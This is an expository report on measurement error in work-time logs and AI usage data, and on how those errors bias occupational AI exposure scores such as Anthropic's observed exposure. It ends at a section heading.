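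In an experiment reported in *Reducing Underreporting by Aggregating Budgeted Time*, Mendoza (2019) found that participants left out less time when they had one combined budget than when each task had its own. The combined budget made less difference for participants with a weaker incentive to underreport. This is the most direct support for the idea that reporting errors depend on incentives. A combined budget makes the total more accurate but gives less detail about where the time went, which is a problem for anyone studying tasks.

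Underreporting hours can also lead to more underreporting. If an audit takes 100 hours but the team logs 95, next year's budget may be 95. If the audit takes 100 hours again, the next team must leave out five to meet the budget. Because the logged hours would match the budget, a researcher who looked only at the logs would think the planning was accurate.

Some auditors charge time spent on one job to another instead of leaving it out, according to research cited in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022). The auditor's weekly total stays correct but the hours for both jobs are wrong, so comparing that total with the length of the working week would not reveal the error.

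The surveys suggest that auditors tend to leave out hours and lawyers tend to pad them. How clients pay may be one reason. Akers and Eaton suggest that audit firms tolerate missing hours because most of their fees are fixed, so an extra hour brings in no extra money. If so, an analyst needs to know how the client pays as well as the worker's occupation, because a lawyer on a fixed fee might also leave out hours.

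### Doctors in training and legal limits

Hospital residents, who are doctors in training, work under limits on shift length. They usually report their own hours, and reporting too many violations may put their training program's accreditation at risk.

Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations*, compared residents' reports at one children's hospital with shifts reconstructed from log-ins to electronic health records. In 36.8% of the 603 four-week blocks they could compare, the computer records showed more duty-hour violations than the resident had reported. They showed fewer in 17.9%, and the two matched in the rest.

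The true share of underreporting may be higher, because the computer records missed work done outside the hospital, before the first log-in or after the last. But dishonesty may not be the main cause. Half of the overlong shifts exceeded the limit by 36 minutes or less. First-year residents could work at most 16 hours, so a resident who worked 16 hours and 25 minutes and rounded to the nearest hour would unintentionally hide a violation.

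Residents in the same hospital could underreport violations and still overreport their total hours. Dziorny and colleagues cite a study of residents in one intensive care unit whose reported hours were 7.3% higher than the hours in their computer records. If residents enter their scheduled shifts, they will overstate their hours on days when they leave early and understate them on days when they stay late, and only the late days can produce a violation.

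### Filling in the log later

Many workers fill in their timesheets days after doing the work. Someone who enters Monday's hours on Friday can look up meetings in a calendar, but unplanned phone calls are less well recorded. If the system requires eight hours, the worker may spread the missing time over whichever projects come to mind. The total will look normal even though the split between projects is partly guesswork.

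*Assessing Physicians’ Recall Bias of Work Hours With a Mobile App* examine​s recall after a longer delay. It compared what 18 doctors said about their hours in monthly interviews with records from a phone app that used location to measure time at work. The doctors' answers were 11.5% to 12% too low, and the shortfall was linked to excessive working hours. The sample is tiny, and an app that tracks location can't distinguish a long meal break from work. Office workers seemed to overestimate their computer use from memory, but this result suggests that memory doesn't always inflate hours.

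Some hours are never logged. In the study of pediatric residents, 23 of the 139 trainees, who accounted for 22% of all blocks, still had no shifts logged several months after the year ended, despite regular reminders. An analyst who drops these blanks has to assume that people who don't fill in timesheets work the same hours as those who do, but the busiest people may have the least time for paperwork.

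### Round numbers

Logs often contain too many round numbers, which statisticians call heaping. Anesthesia bills show it clearly. US insurers pay anesthesia practitioners partly by the minute and require exact times. *Comparison of Anesthesia Times and Billing Patterns by Anesthesia Practitioners* (Sun, Dutton and Jena, 2018) examined 6.3 million cases and found 66,920 that lasted exactly 60 minutes, compared with 49,985 at 59 minutes and 47,331 at 61. The count at 60 is about 38% higher than the average of the other two.

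Heaping doesn't prove padding, because people can round down as well as up. Sun and colleagues therefore checked whether the practitioners who rounded most also reported longer times than expected, given the operation, the patient and the hospital. If times were reported exactly, about 20% would be multiples of five minutes. Among the 5% of practitioners who rounded most, 54% of reported times were multiples of five, and cases ran 21.5 minutes longer than expected. Among the next 5%, 32% of reported times were multiples of five, but cases ran no longer than expected.

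Rounding alone can't explain the extra 21.5 minutes, because rounding a whole number of minutes up to the next multiple of five adds at most four. The heaviest rounders either added time in some other way or had slower cases for reasons the data don't capture. At the median commercial rate in a 2014 survey, 21.5 minutes was worth about $95 per case. Since the next group showed no excess, an analyst shouldn't treat every round number as a sign of dishonesty.

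Even when everyone is honest, the rounding rule can change the result. Suppose that a worker does three tasks, which take 2, 4 and 7 minutes, and logs each separately:

| Rule | First task | Second task | Third task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minutes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Up to the next six minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| To the nearest six minutes | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Up to the next quarter-hour | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
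| To the nearest quarter-hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Billing in lawyers' six-minute units nearly doubles the true time for the three tasks, while rounding to the nearest quarter-hour records all three as zero. Rounding to the nearest unit is often harmless for long tasks, because the errors go both ways and tend to cancel out. But tasks shorter than half a unit always round to zero, so their errors all go the same way.

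Rounding up to six-minute units adds about three minutes per entry on average, whatever the length of the task. That makes little difference to a long meeting, but an eight-minute call is logged as 12 minutes, 50% longer than it took. Rounding therefore inflates the hours of jobs made up of many short tasks more than those of jobs made up of a few long ones. Eight hours of ten-minute tasks would be logged as 9.6 hours, while four two-hour tasks would still be logged as eight.

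The same problem affects the task weights behind exposure scores. If a worker spends six hours writing a report and two hours answering 30 messages, at four minutes each, messages take up 25% of the day. Logging each message separately and rounding up to six minutes raises the messages' share to 33%, while rounding to the nearest quarter-hour reduces it to zero. Logging all the messages as one two-hour entry would give the right share under either rule, if the worker knows how long they took altogether.

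## What goes wrong when working time is sorted into tasks?

A worker can log the right number of hours but assign them to the wrong task. This can distort estimates of AI exposure more than overstating hours does, because an occupation's score depends on how its time is divided between tasks, not on total hours.

### Codes that don't fit the work

Organizations often choose time codes to suit their budgeting and billing. Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994), in *Understanding Software Development Processes, Organizations, and Technologies*, studied a group of about 3,000 software developers whose managers tracked work by "feature", a piece of functionality that a customer would pay for. A feature code shows whom to charge, but it combines time spent writing the software, testing it and waiting for a free laboratory.

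Perry and colleagues designed a diary with separate codes for the stage of development, the activity and the reason for any time spent on something else. Thirteen developers filled it in for a year. Most of their projects were in the coding stage, but they spent only about half of their hours coding. An analyst who labeled every hour by the project's stage would have put the other half in the wrong category.

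Better codes didn't make the diaries precise. An observer followed seven developers for five full days each. On one of those days, a developer made a single diary entry, "Working High Level Design", for 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The observer's notes for that day have 13 entries and show only about five hours of design. The rest included administration, lunch, colleagues' questions and the results of a company survey. The developer also stopped work 55 minutes earlier than the diary showed. Perry and colleagues describe this comparison as typical.

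The daily totals were much more accurate than the categories. Perry's developers overstated their time by only 2.8% a day on average, according to *Combining Self-reported and Automatic Data to Improve Programming Effort Measurement* (Hochstein, Basili and colleagues, 2005). But agreement between diary and observer ranged from 95% for one developer to 58% for another, so a check on total hours would have missed most of the disagreement.

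Unplanned interruptions caused many of the errors. The developers spent an average of 75 minutes a day in conversations and messages that they hadn't planned, and 68% of these contacts lasted less than five minutes. A diary with one-hour slots can't record them separately, so their time is counted as part of whatever task they interrupted. Finer slots would help only up to a point, because developers can switch activities too often to log by hand. Never Work in Theory's *Software Developers' Perceptions of Productivity* (2015) describes a study in which developers switched activity 47 times an hour.

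Work logs need a rule for recording tasks done at the same time. If a nurse spends ten minutes changing a dressing while asking the patient about pain, the nurse could record all ten minutes under the main task, split them between the two tasks, or record ten minutes for each. All three rules are defensible, but the last makes the recorded time exceed the time worked, and two nurses who do the same work under different rules will appear to do different jobs.

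A catch-all code can be correct but too broad for measuring exposure. "Administration" could mean drafting emails, which a chatbot can speed up, or carrying forms between buildings, which it can't. If administration takes up 20% of an occupation's logged hours, the occupation's exposure score could vary by as much as 0.20 depending on which tasks the code covers. Perry's diary dealt with this by requiring developers to write a comment whenever they chose "Other".

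### Nurses' records against an observer's

The size of these errors by category is easier to see in nursing. In *A comparison of self-reported and observational work sampling techniques*, Ampt, Westbrook and colleagues (2007) asked nine ward nurses in an Australian hospital to record what they were doing at random reminders for eight and a half weeks. Observers then recorded nurses' work at random moments for four and a half weeks, using the same kind of task list.

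| Activity | Nurses' own records | Observers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 33% | 40% |
| Documentation | 19% | 8% |
| Ward-related tasks | 3% | 7% |
| Clinical discussion | about 15% | about 15% |
| Medication | about 13% | about 13% |
| Breaks | about 12% | about 12% |

Documentation is 11 percentage points higher in the nurses' own records, and patient care and ward tasks together are 11 points lower. Half the categories match, and the error is concentrated in the split between paperwork and physical work. This is a problem for measuring AI exposure because paperwork is the part of nursing that a language model is most likely to speed up.

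It isn't clear why the nurses recorded so much documentation. A nurse at a desk can respond to a reminder more easily than one who is washing a patient. The nurses also disliked the method and produced only 667 records. The two studies covered different weeks, but the true share of paperwork seems unlikely to have more than halved between them.

Observers make mistakes too. *How do we use the time?*, a study of psychiatric nurses, points out that sampling can miss tasks that nurses put off until the end of a shift, such as documentation. *Mapping nurses' activities in surgical hospital wards* adds that self-reports can be better for staff who move over long distances or whose work is mostly thinking. An observer can see a nurse giving an injection but can't tell whether an analyst looking at a screen is checking a forecast or thinking about something unrelated to work. Observation therefore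 works worst for the desk jobs that tend to have the highest exposure scores.

### Do activity traces solve the problem?

Software that records working time doesn't rely on a worker's memory or round the times. Shape of Code's *When task time measurements are not reported by developers* (2025) found no excess of round-number start or end times in automatically recorded programming tasks. But an analyst has to decide how long a gap between two recorded events can be and still count as work.

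Researchers have chosen different cut-offs. IJmker and colleagues used 30 seconds for office workers, while Hochstein and colleagues used 45 minutes and mention a programming study that used 15 minutes. These cut-offs would give different totals for an office worker who is at a desk from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and whose trace has five ten-minute gaps for reading, one 20-minute gap for thinking through a problem and one 40-minute gap for lunch. Only the lunch gap is not work, so the true working time is 440 minutes.

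| Longest gap counted as work | Recorded work | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 370 minutes | −70 |
| 15 minutes | 420 minutes | −20 |
| 45 minutes | 480 minutes | +40 |

A 30-minute cut-off would get this day exactly right, but it would count someone else's 25-minute lunch as work. The cut-off also affects the recorded mix of tasks. With the 30-second cut-off, all reading and thinking disappears, and typing appears to fill the whole day.

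Hochstein and colleagues tested traces against direct observation of two programmers. One of them, a professional, worked for 9.05 hours over six sessions. Software that captured edits, typed commands, program runs and compiles (the step that turns code into a working program) gave 9.08 hours. The same calculation using only the compiles gave 6.2 hours, about 30% too low. The programmer's own log of start and stop times gave 8.98 hours. So a trace can measure total time well if it captures enough kinds of event, but in this case a careful log did almost as well.

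Those conditions were unusually favorable because the work took place on one system, and logging in and out marked the start and end of each session. Even so, the professional once went 20 minutes without producing an event because he was reading code and the results of earlier runs. The trace could show that he was probably still working, but not what he was working on.

Traces did less well in university classes, where students worked unobserved on programming assignments. On average, the software recorded 3.7 fewer hours per assignment than the students reported, even though the comparison excluded work they said they had done on other machines. Some students exaggerated and others forgot to fill in their logs, so neither record reliably shows how long they worked.

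The researchers also tried to improve the trace by having the software ask students, at each compile, how long they had been working since a break. More than half of the answers came within three minutes of the previous compile, when students should have left the question blank. Hochstein and colleagues suspect that some students misunderstood the question and others typed any number to get past it.

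Work away from the screen is a bigger problem for estimates of AI exposure. A lawyer's trace may show contract drafting in detail but miss court appearances, phone calls and conversations in the corridor. Language models can do little of the work that such a trace misses, so task weights taken from it will tend to overstate the occupation's exposure.

A trace may also record work that nobody did. A "mouse jiggler", for example, is a device or program that moves the cursor so that an idle computer looks busy, and an idle-time cut-off will count those movements as continuous work. It's hard to know how common this is, because successful faking looks like real work in the record.

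### Event logs and the search for work to automate

Companies also use traces to look for work they could automate. One method, process mining, uses time-stamped events from business software to reconstruct how each order or invoice moved through the organization. The results depend on the quality of the event log, and specialists treat log quality as a serious problem.

*A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) divides recording errors into missing, incorrect, imprecise and irrelevant data, and lists causes such as unsynchronized clocks and overly coarse timestamps. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) uses a parcel delivery example to show how a log can contain an event that never happened, or put real events in the wrong order because someone recorded one late.

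Late recording could mislead a company that wants to automate invoice approvals. If a manager approves 20 invoices by phone on Monday and a clerk enters the approvals in two minutes on Friday, the log will show a four-day delay followed by 20 approvals that took six seconds each. The log omits the time the manager spent reading the invoices, so approval looks trivial.

Event logs can also have category errors. *A Multi-View Framework to Detect Redundant Activity Labels* (2021) addresses systems that use several names for the same activity. If "check invoice" and "verify bill" mean the same thing, a log that lists them separately makes one large task look like two small ones, and neither may seem worth automating.

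Some event logs are work logs in another form. *Cancer Research UK Drug Discovery Process Mining* (2018) describes a scale of log quality and gives service engineers' worksheets as an example of records with missing or badly recorded events. Process-mining software won't recover the hours that an engineer forgot to write down.

### Where task weights come from

Most exposure indices take their task weights from O*NET or a language model rather than from timesheets and traces, which rarely cover whole occupations in comparable categories.

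O*NET's surveys ask workers how often they do each task, with seven options from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) was an early attempt to turn the answers into shares of a job. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) did the same for 12,495 tasks, and Mouchel and colleagues use the resulting weights.

Bouquet and Sheffi state that their figures are shares of working time only if all the tasks in an occupation take equally long. That assumption is often badly wrong. If somebody takes ten three-minute phone calls a day and spends three hours on one report, frequency alone would give the calls 91% of the weight, although they take up 14% of the time.

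Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, tried to supply the missing durations. They first turned O*NET's answers into daily rates, so that "several times daily" became two and "hourly or more" became seven. They then showed GPT-5.2 pairs of tasks from the same occupation and asked which takes longer each time a worker does it. Finally, they calculated durations that fit the model's ranking and fill a seven-hour day:

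Σ (times per day × hours each time) = 7.

The missing hour of a standard eight-hour day allows for breaks and for work that O*NET doesn't list. The calculation also assumes that nobody does two tasks at once.

To check the rankings, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to compare the same kinds of task. The method's rankings agreed with the workers' combined rankings about as well as a typical individual worker's did. This is reassuring about the order of the tasks, but the workers only said which task takes longer, not how much longer. The ranking would be the same whether writing a contract takes twice or four times as long as answering a client's question. In 64% of occupations, the calculation had no solution until the researchers dropped part of the ranking.

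Anthropic simply asked Claude for the time shares. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that the only check on its answers was whether they stayed consistent when the wording of the prompt changed. They had tried asking a model for task durations directly, and found that the tasks added up to more time than people work in a week. (Shares can avoid that particular problem, since an analyst can scale them to add up to 100%.)

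The two sets of time shares have only a moderate rank correlation, 0.55. Even this slightly overstates their agreement, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set one of their method's thresholds partly by looking for the best match with Anthropic's estimates. Both sets also rely on language models, so they could contain the same mistakes about how people spend their working time.

### From wrong weights to a wrong score

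An occupation's score is the weighted sum of its task exposures. If the exposures are right and only the weights are wrong, subtracting the true score from the recorded one gives

error in score = Σ (recorded weight − true weight) × task exposure.

Here is an analyst whose log shows too much report writing and too few client meetings:

| Task | Exposure | True weight | Recorded weight | Contribution to error |
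|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting clients | 0 | 50% | 35% | 0 |
| Analyzing data | 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Writing reports | 1 | 20% | 35% | +0.15 |
| Occupation score | | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |

Both sets of weights add up to 100%, so any time wrongly credited to one task must come from another. The error is the share of time moved, multiplied by the difference in exposure between the two tasks. Moving 15% of the week from a task that scores 0 to one that scores 1 raises measured exposure by 0.15. Moving time between two tasks with the same exposure causes no error, regardless of how much is moved.

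The same calculation works for the nurses studied by Ampt and colleagues. If documentation scores 1 and patient care and ward tasks score 0, using the nurses' own records instead of the observers' raises the occupation's score by 0.11. If documentation scores 0.5, the increase is about 0.06.

Padding doesn't change the score if the worker inflates every task by the same proportion, because each task's weight is its share of the total hours logged. Suppose the analyst works 40 hours, with 20 on meetings, 12 on data and 8 on reports, but pads every entry by a quarter. The log then shows 25, 15 and 10 hours, so the weights are still 50%, 30% and 20%, and the score is still 0.35.

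If the analyst instead adds all ten extra hours to report writing, the log shows 20, 12 and 18 hours. The weights become 40%, 24% and 36%, and the score rises to 0.48. Both logs total 50 hours, so anyone correcting an exposure score needs to know which tasks were padded as well as how much time was added.

### How much the choice of weights matters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time shares with the 2023 rubric's weights for core and supplemental tasks. The task exposures were the same in both cases, so the weights account for all of the difference:

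| Occupation | Exposed share, core tasks counted double | Exposed share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Data entry keyers | 77% | 94% |
| Telemarketers | 90% | 86% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 76% | 80% |

The result for massage therapists is easy to believe, because their exposed tasks include keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists, which take little time compared with giving massages. The jump for actuaries depends more on the method. Actuaries would have to spend nearly nine-tenths of their time on tasks such as analyzing statistics and calculating premiums, and very little on negotiating or explaining contract terms to customers. That could be right, but actuaries weren't among the five occupations whose workers checked the rankings.

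Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switched to time shares, and nine of the eleven were clerical or customer service jobs. These changes don't show that clerical work is much less exposed than people thought. Telemarketers left the list after their score fell by only four percentage points, and bookkeeping clerks left it even though their score rose. They lost their places because actuaries, economists and other analytical occupations rose past them, which raised the score needed to make the top 25 from 73% to 87%.

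The 25 least exposed occupations stayed the same. This follows from the error formula, because moving hours between tasks hardly changes a job's score when almost none of its tasks are exposed.

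## How are AI conversations turned into exposure scores?

An occupation's exposure score depends on its task weights and on a score for each task. AI companies can now base the task scores on records of what people ask their systems to do. They sample conversations, remove personal details, use a language model to label the work, match the labels to O*NET and add up the results by occupation. Companies make different choices at each step, so the same conversation may count toward different tasks at different companies, or toward none at some.

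### Choosing the sample

For *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers randomly sampled about 100,000 US conversations with the free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. Iscenko and colleagues used Gemini data from April 6 to 19, 2026. The data came from the chatbot app, AI Mode in Google Search and the free tier of Google's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude use, used seven-day samples until its mid-2026 report, which used conversations sampled every day.

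An unusual week can skew a short sample. In Anthropic's daily data, tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Google's two-week sample includes that deadline, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that it may have made tax-related occupations more prominent. Anthropic built its observed exposure measure from August and November 2025 data, which would miss the April rush. Accountants could therefore appear to use AI more in Google's data than in Anthropic's, even if they used both chatbots in the same way.

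The companies then separate work from other use. Work accounts for about 14% of conversations in Google's app and AI search, but 98.8% of requests through its API. Google's classifier relies only on the text, which can be ambiguous. A request for a workout plan could come from someone who wants to get fit or from a personal trainer preparing for a client. When Anthropic sorted conversations that produced a plan or strategy, its classifier labeled 44% as work and 49% as personal.

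### What counts as one use

The four companies attach their labels to different units:

| Company | Unit that gets a label | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A conversation or API record | One O*NET task |
| OpenAI | A message | O*NET work activities |
| Microsoft | A conversation, labeled once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action | Any number of the 332 intermediate work activities |
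| Google | A cluster of similar interactions | An O*NET occupation and task |

OpenAI's row describes the 2025 study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues, which mapped work-related messages to O*NET activities (Harvard Gazette, 2025). A later study, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), also classified individual messages, but sorted them into a separate list of work tasks. It covered 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations that use ChatGPT Enterprise.

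Suppose a café owner sends a chatbot eight messages about writing a job advertisement and two about printing it. OpenAI's method would count eight messages about writing and two about printing. Anthropic's would count one conversation and probably assign it to a recruitment task, so the printing would not be counted. Google's would give one label to the whole cluster of conversations that included this one.

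Microsoft's method would assign half of the conversation to each of two user goals, writing and operating office equipment, even though the messages split eight to two. It would also record what the AI did. For the printing question, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI's action is to train somebody to use it. In 40% of the Copilot conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no work activity in common.

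None of these units is clearly right. Counting messages gives more weight to tasks that need a lot of back-and-forth, which may reflect effort or a chatbot's repeated mistakes. Counting conversations gives a quick question the same weight as an afternoon of drafting. None of the units measures working time, so a task with twice as many uses as another may still take up less of people's day.

### Matching conversations to O*NET

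Sources disagree about how Anthropic matches conversations to tasks. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, describe software that turns the conversation and each O*NET task description into lists of numbers and picks the task whose numbers are closest to the conversation's. *Working with AI* describes a hierarchical classification, which narrows the choice in stages. In both accounts, Anthropic matches each conversation to one task, which links it to an occupation.

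The occupation matched to a conversation may not be the user's. More than 30 occupations have their own programming tasks in O*NET, and a request to fix some code rarely shows which of those jobs the user has. Microsoft's researchers avoided this problem by using intermediate activities. Only one of these covers programming, so they could credit the conversation to every occupation that involves it.

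This can spread the credit too widely. Passenger attendants have the third-highest score in Microsoft's ranking, above writers, because chatbots often provide information and so do attendants. But attendants give much of that information in person, to people who may also need help with their luggage. Microsoft's method can therefore credit occupations whose workers couldn't use the chatbot for that part of their job. Anthropic's method can instead credit the wrong occupation.

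*How Organizations Use AI* had better information about who was asking, because it had job titles for many ChatGPT Enterprise users. It used these titles to group users by type of job and seniority. It counted users without a usable title in their organization's totals but recorded their jobs as missing.

All of these pipelines rely on classifiers that make mistakes, and the companies checked them in different ways. Microsoft had three people label conversations without seeing the classifier's answers. Google's pipeline discards the full text of conversations before it forms clusters, so Google couldn't easily check the final labels against individual conversations. Instead, it generated artificial conversations from known O*NET and household categories and measured how often the pipeline recovered the right category. It also measured agreement among human raters, with and without the AI's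 ratings included, and asked people whether they approved of the AI's labels.

Iscenko and colleagues report that the classifiers did at least as well as human experts in these tests. Microsoft's blind labels are a stricter check, because someone who sees a plausible label may approve it even when another fits better. Artificial conversations are also likely to be clearer than real ones, because the generator starts from the category that the pipeline has to find.

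### How much use is enough?

A company also has to decide how many uses a task needs before it counts. Minimums protect privacy and remove stray matches, but they change the results. Google counts a task if at least 25 users worldwide attempted it. Under this rule, 29% of occupations have no counted tasks. In the median occupation among the rest, 21% of tasks count. Anthropic's first study of Claude conversations required 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

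*Working with AI* shows that the estimated share of workers affected by AI can depend heavily on how much Copilot use an activity needs before it is counted. With a cutoff of 1% of use, almost no US workers have half of their work in counted activities, but with a cutoff of 0.01%, nearly all of them do. The researchers chose 0.05% because it left the fewest occupations at exactly zero or 100%, which made occupations easier to compare. They conclude that usage data can't give a reliable figure for the share of workers affected, although the ranking of occupations changes little with the cutoff.

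The more detailed the categories, the more conversations a sample needs for each category to reach a fixed minimum. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) sorted roughly 21,000 work-related conversations into intermediate work activities. The 54th most common activity, assessing people's living, work or social needs, had only 63. O*NET has more than 50 times as many tasks as intermediate activities, so a sample that size would leave most tasks with very few conversations or none.

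### From tasks to occupations

Google reports the share of an occupation's tasks that pass the minimum. For each activity that passes the 0.05% cutoff, Microsoft multiplies the activity's weight in the occupation by the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task and by the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. It then adds up the results to get the occupation's "AI applicability score".

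Interpreters and translators have the highest score, 0.49. Copilot users frequently do 98% of the occupation's activities, by weight. The AI completes the task in 88% of the relevant conversations and can help with at least a moderate part of the work in 57%. An occupation can therefore score below 0.5 even when nearly all of its activities appear in the usage record.

The researchers used a smaller language model to label whether the AI had completed each task. For single conversations, these labels had a correlation of only 0.28 with users' thumbs-up ratings, but the correlation rose above 0.75 when the researchers averaged by activity. The completion rates therefore seem good enough to compare activities but not to judge individual conversations.

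### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, designed observed exposure to find tasks that AI could speed up and that people are already handing over to it at work. Mouchel and colleagues, who used Anthropic's released task scores to calibrate their own index, set out the formula. A task scores zero unless it meets two conditions:

- It has at least 100 work-related observations, from Claude conversations and API traffic combined.
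- Its β, the 2023 rating by Eloundou and colleagues, is at least 0.5.

A task that meets both conditions gets a score between 0.5 and 1:

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated conversations + API records) ÷ (all work conversations + API records).

Anthropic treats a conversation as automated if Claude does the task with little or no input from the user. This includes simple instructions, such as translating a document, and feedback loops, such as asking for an edit and then a more casual version. The formula treats all API traffic as automated because companies use the API to build Claude into their own systems. If a task has 600 work conversations, half of them automated, and 400 API records, its automated share is 700 out of 1,000, and its score is 0.85. Without the API records, the score would be 0.75.

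The occupation's score is the usual time-weighted sum of its task scores. Here is an invented occupation with three tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Observations | 2023 rating | Automated share | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports | 40% | 20,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Answering clients' questions | 35% | 80 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Inspecting sites | 25% | 5,000 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
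| Occupation | 100% | | | | | 0.30 |

Twenty more conversations about clients' questions, with the same automated share, would raise the occupation's score from 0.30 to 0.56, but 20,000 more about drafting reports wouldn't change it. If raters also raised their rating of site inspections from 0 to 0.5, the score would reach 0.75, even though nobody had used Claude more for inspections.

These scores count tasks with no automated use at half weight, so they don't equal the share of work that people do with Claude. An occupation that used Claude for every task, but always collaboratively, would score 50%. Massenkoff and McCrory write that Claude covers 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but under their formula, a score of 33% means that the counted tasks take up between 33% and 66% of working time.

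The formula also doesn't account for whether Claude did the task well, so a hundred failed attempts count as much as a hundred successes. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic separately calculated job exposure with success rates included and found that this changed which jobs appeared exposed.

### When usage can't overrule the ratings

Requiring a 2023 rating of at least 0.5 filters tasks by whether raters that year thought a model could feasibly help with them. The raters imagined a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. A task they rated 0 on that basis cannot get a positive score, however much people use Claude for it.

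Massenkoff and McCrory report that tasks rated 0 account for just 3% of Claude use, so the filter discards little of the record. But the discarded use could be spread over many tasks. According to Mouchel and colleagues, 100 observations are about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a total of about four million. Three percent of that is 120,000 observations, enough in principle for 1,200 tasks to reach the 100-observation minimum. The real number is probably much lower, because use tends to concentrate on a few tasks. Still, only 1,354 of the 17,992 tasks in Anthropic's file have a positive score, so even a few hundred more would be a substantial addition.

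There is a reasonable case for the filter. Massenkoff and McCrory want to track how quickly actual use catches up with what AI could do, which requires a separate measure of feasibility. The filter may also remove bad matches. If a classifier assigns a conversation to pruning trees, the user was more likely asking for advice than having Claude do the task. However, this argument gets weaker as the feasibility ratings age, because more of what the filter removes will be genuine use. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating the ratings.

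The filter also makes observed exposure a poor test of the 2023 ratings, because a task rated 0 can't have a positive observed score. Mouchel and colleagues compared tasks that have a positive score with tasks that don't. In a random pair with one task of each kind, the task with the positive score has the higher rating about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks that pass the filter, the figure is only 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, though ties are also more common because only two ratings remain, 0.5 and 1. Some of the 77% reflects real agreement, since people seldom use Claude for tasks rated 0, but the filter guarantees part of it.

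### Rare tasks and workers who score zero

Tasks from small occupations are less likely to reach the 100-observation minimum. *Working with AI* lists 846,370 market research analysts in the United States and 1,460 geographers. If each worker used Claude equally often for a task specific to their job, the analysts' task would produce about 580 times as many observations as the geographers' task. The geographers' task could therefore miss the minimum even if the analysts' task had more than 50,000 observations.

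Anthropic divides conversations between similar tasks, which creates another problem. If 150 conversations fit two nearly identical tasks, each gets 75. If the minimum applies after this division, both tasks score zero, although one combined task would have met it. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that deciding how to treat rare tasks that closely resemble heavily used ones is a matter of judgment.

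30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. Most of these zeros are probably about right. But a zero can also mean that workers are slow to adopt AI, use another company's product, or do the task too rarely for it to show up. For example, AI could help with authorizing drug refills. The 2023 raters gave that task the full score of 1, and Massenkoff and McCrory think that was correct, but they hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it.

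Anthropic set the minimum for privacy and reliability, according to Mouchel and colleagues. Neither the choice of 100 nor the half weight for collaborative use has a firm basis in evidence. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involved judgment calls, but they found that the ranking of occupations stayed almost the same when they made those calls differently.

Their finding matches Microsoft's experience with its own cutoff. It supports using observed exposure to compare occupations, but not to measure how exposed each one is. The 30% of workers with no exposure and the 33% coverage of computer and mathematical jobs would both change with a different minimum, even if the ranking stayed the same. The stable ranking also doesn't rule out errors that all the versions share, such as those caused by relying on Claude's users.

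### From chats to agent sessions

These methods suited a time when people mostly exchanged messages with a chatbot. Many now use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. In its mid-2026 report, Anthropic says Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks of this kind, and chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

The median conversation that produces a blog post or article in Claude's chat app or Cowork, a product for longer tasks, has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a single human prompt. Counting messages would make the first look like 13 times as much use as the second, while counting conversations would treat them as equal.

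A method that assigns only one task to each conversation misses work when a session includes several. An agent asked to build a web shop might plan the pages, write the code, test it and draft the product descriptions. Those tasks belong to several occupations, but the method can count only one of them. Sessions also differ greatly in size, yet each counts as one observation. Among work conversations in the chat app and Cowork, those that build an app use more than three times as much computation as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as much as the median.

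The change also affects the automated share. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. If people switch from chatting about a task to delegating it, the task's observed exposure can rise from 0.5 toward 1 even if they do no more work with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory would want the score to rise in this case, because they expect automated use to affect jobs more than collaborative use does.

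But companies define automation differently. In Google's data, attempts to automate a task from start to finish made up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work. Anthropic's first study classed 43% of Claude use as automation. Google's figure covers a narrower range of work and different users, but its definition is also stricter, since Anthropic counts repeated requests for edits as automation.

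Anthropic has responded by labeling what each conversation produces, such as a report, an email or a piece of code. Its classifier found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. The labels should make long sessions easier to interpret, but each covers only the main output, so the web shop's product descriptions would still not be counted. The published observed exposure scores don't use these labels. Their data end in November 2025, when the shift to agents was still at an early stage.

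## How often are AI conversations matched to the wrong task or occupation?

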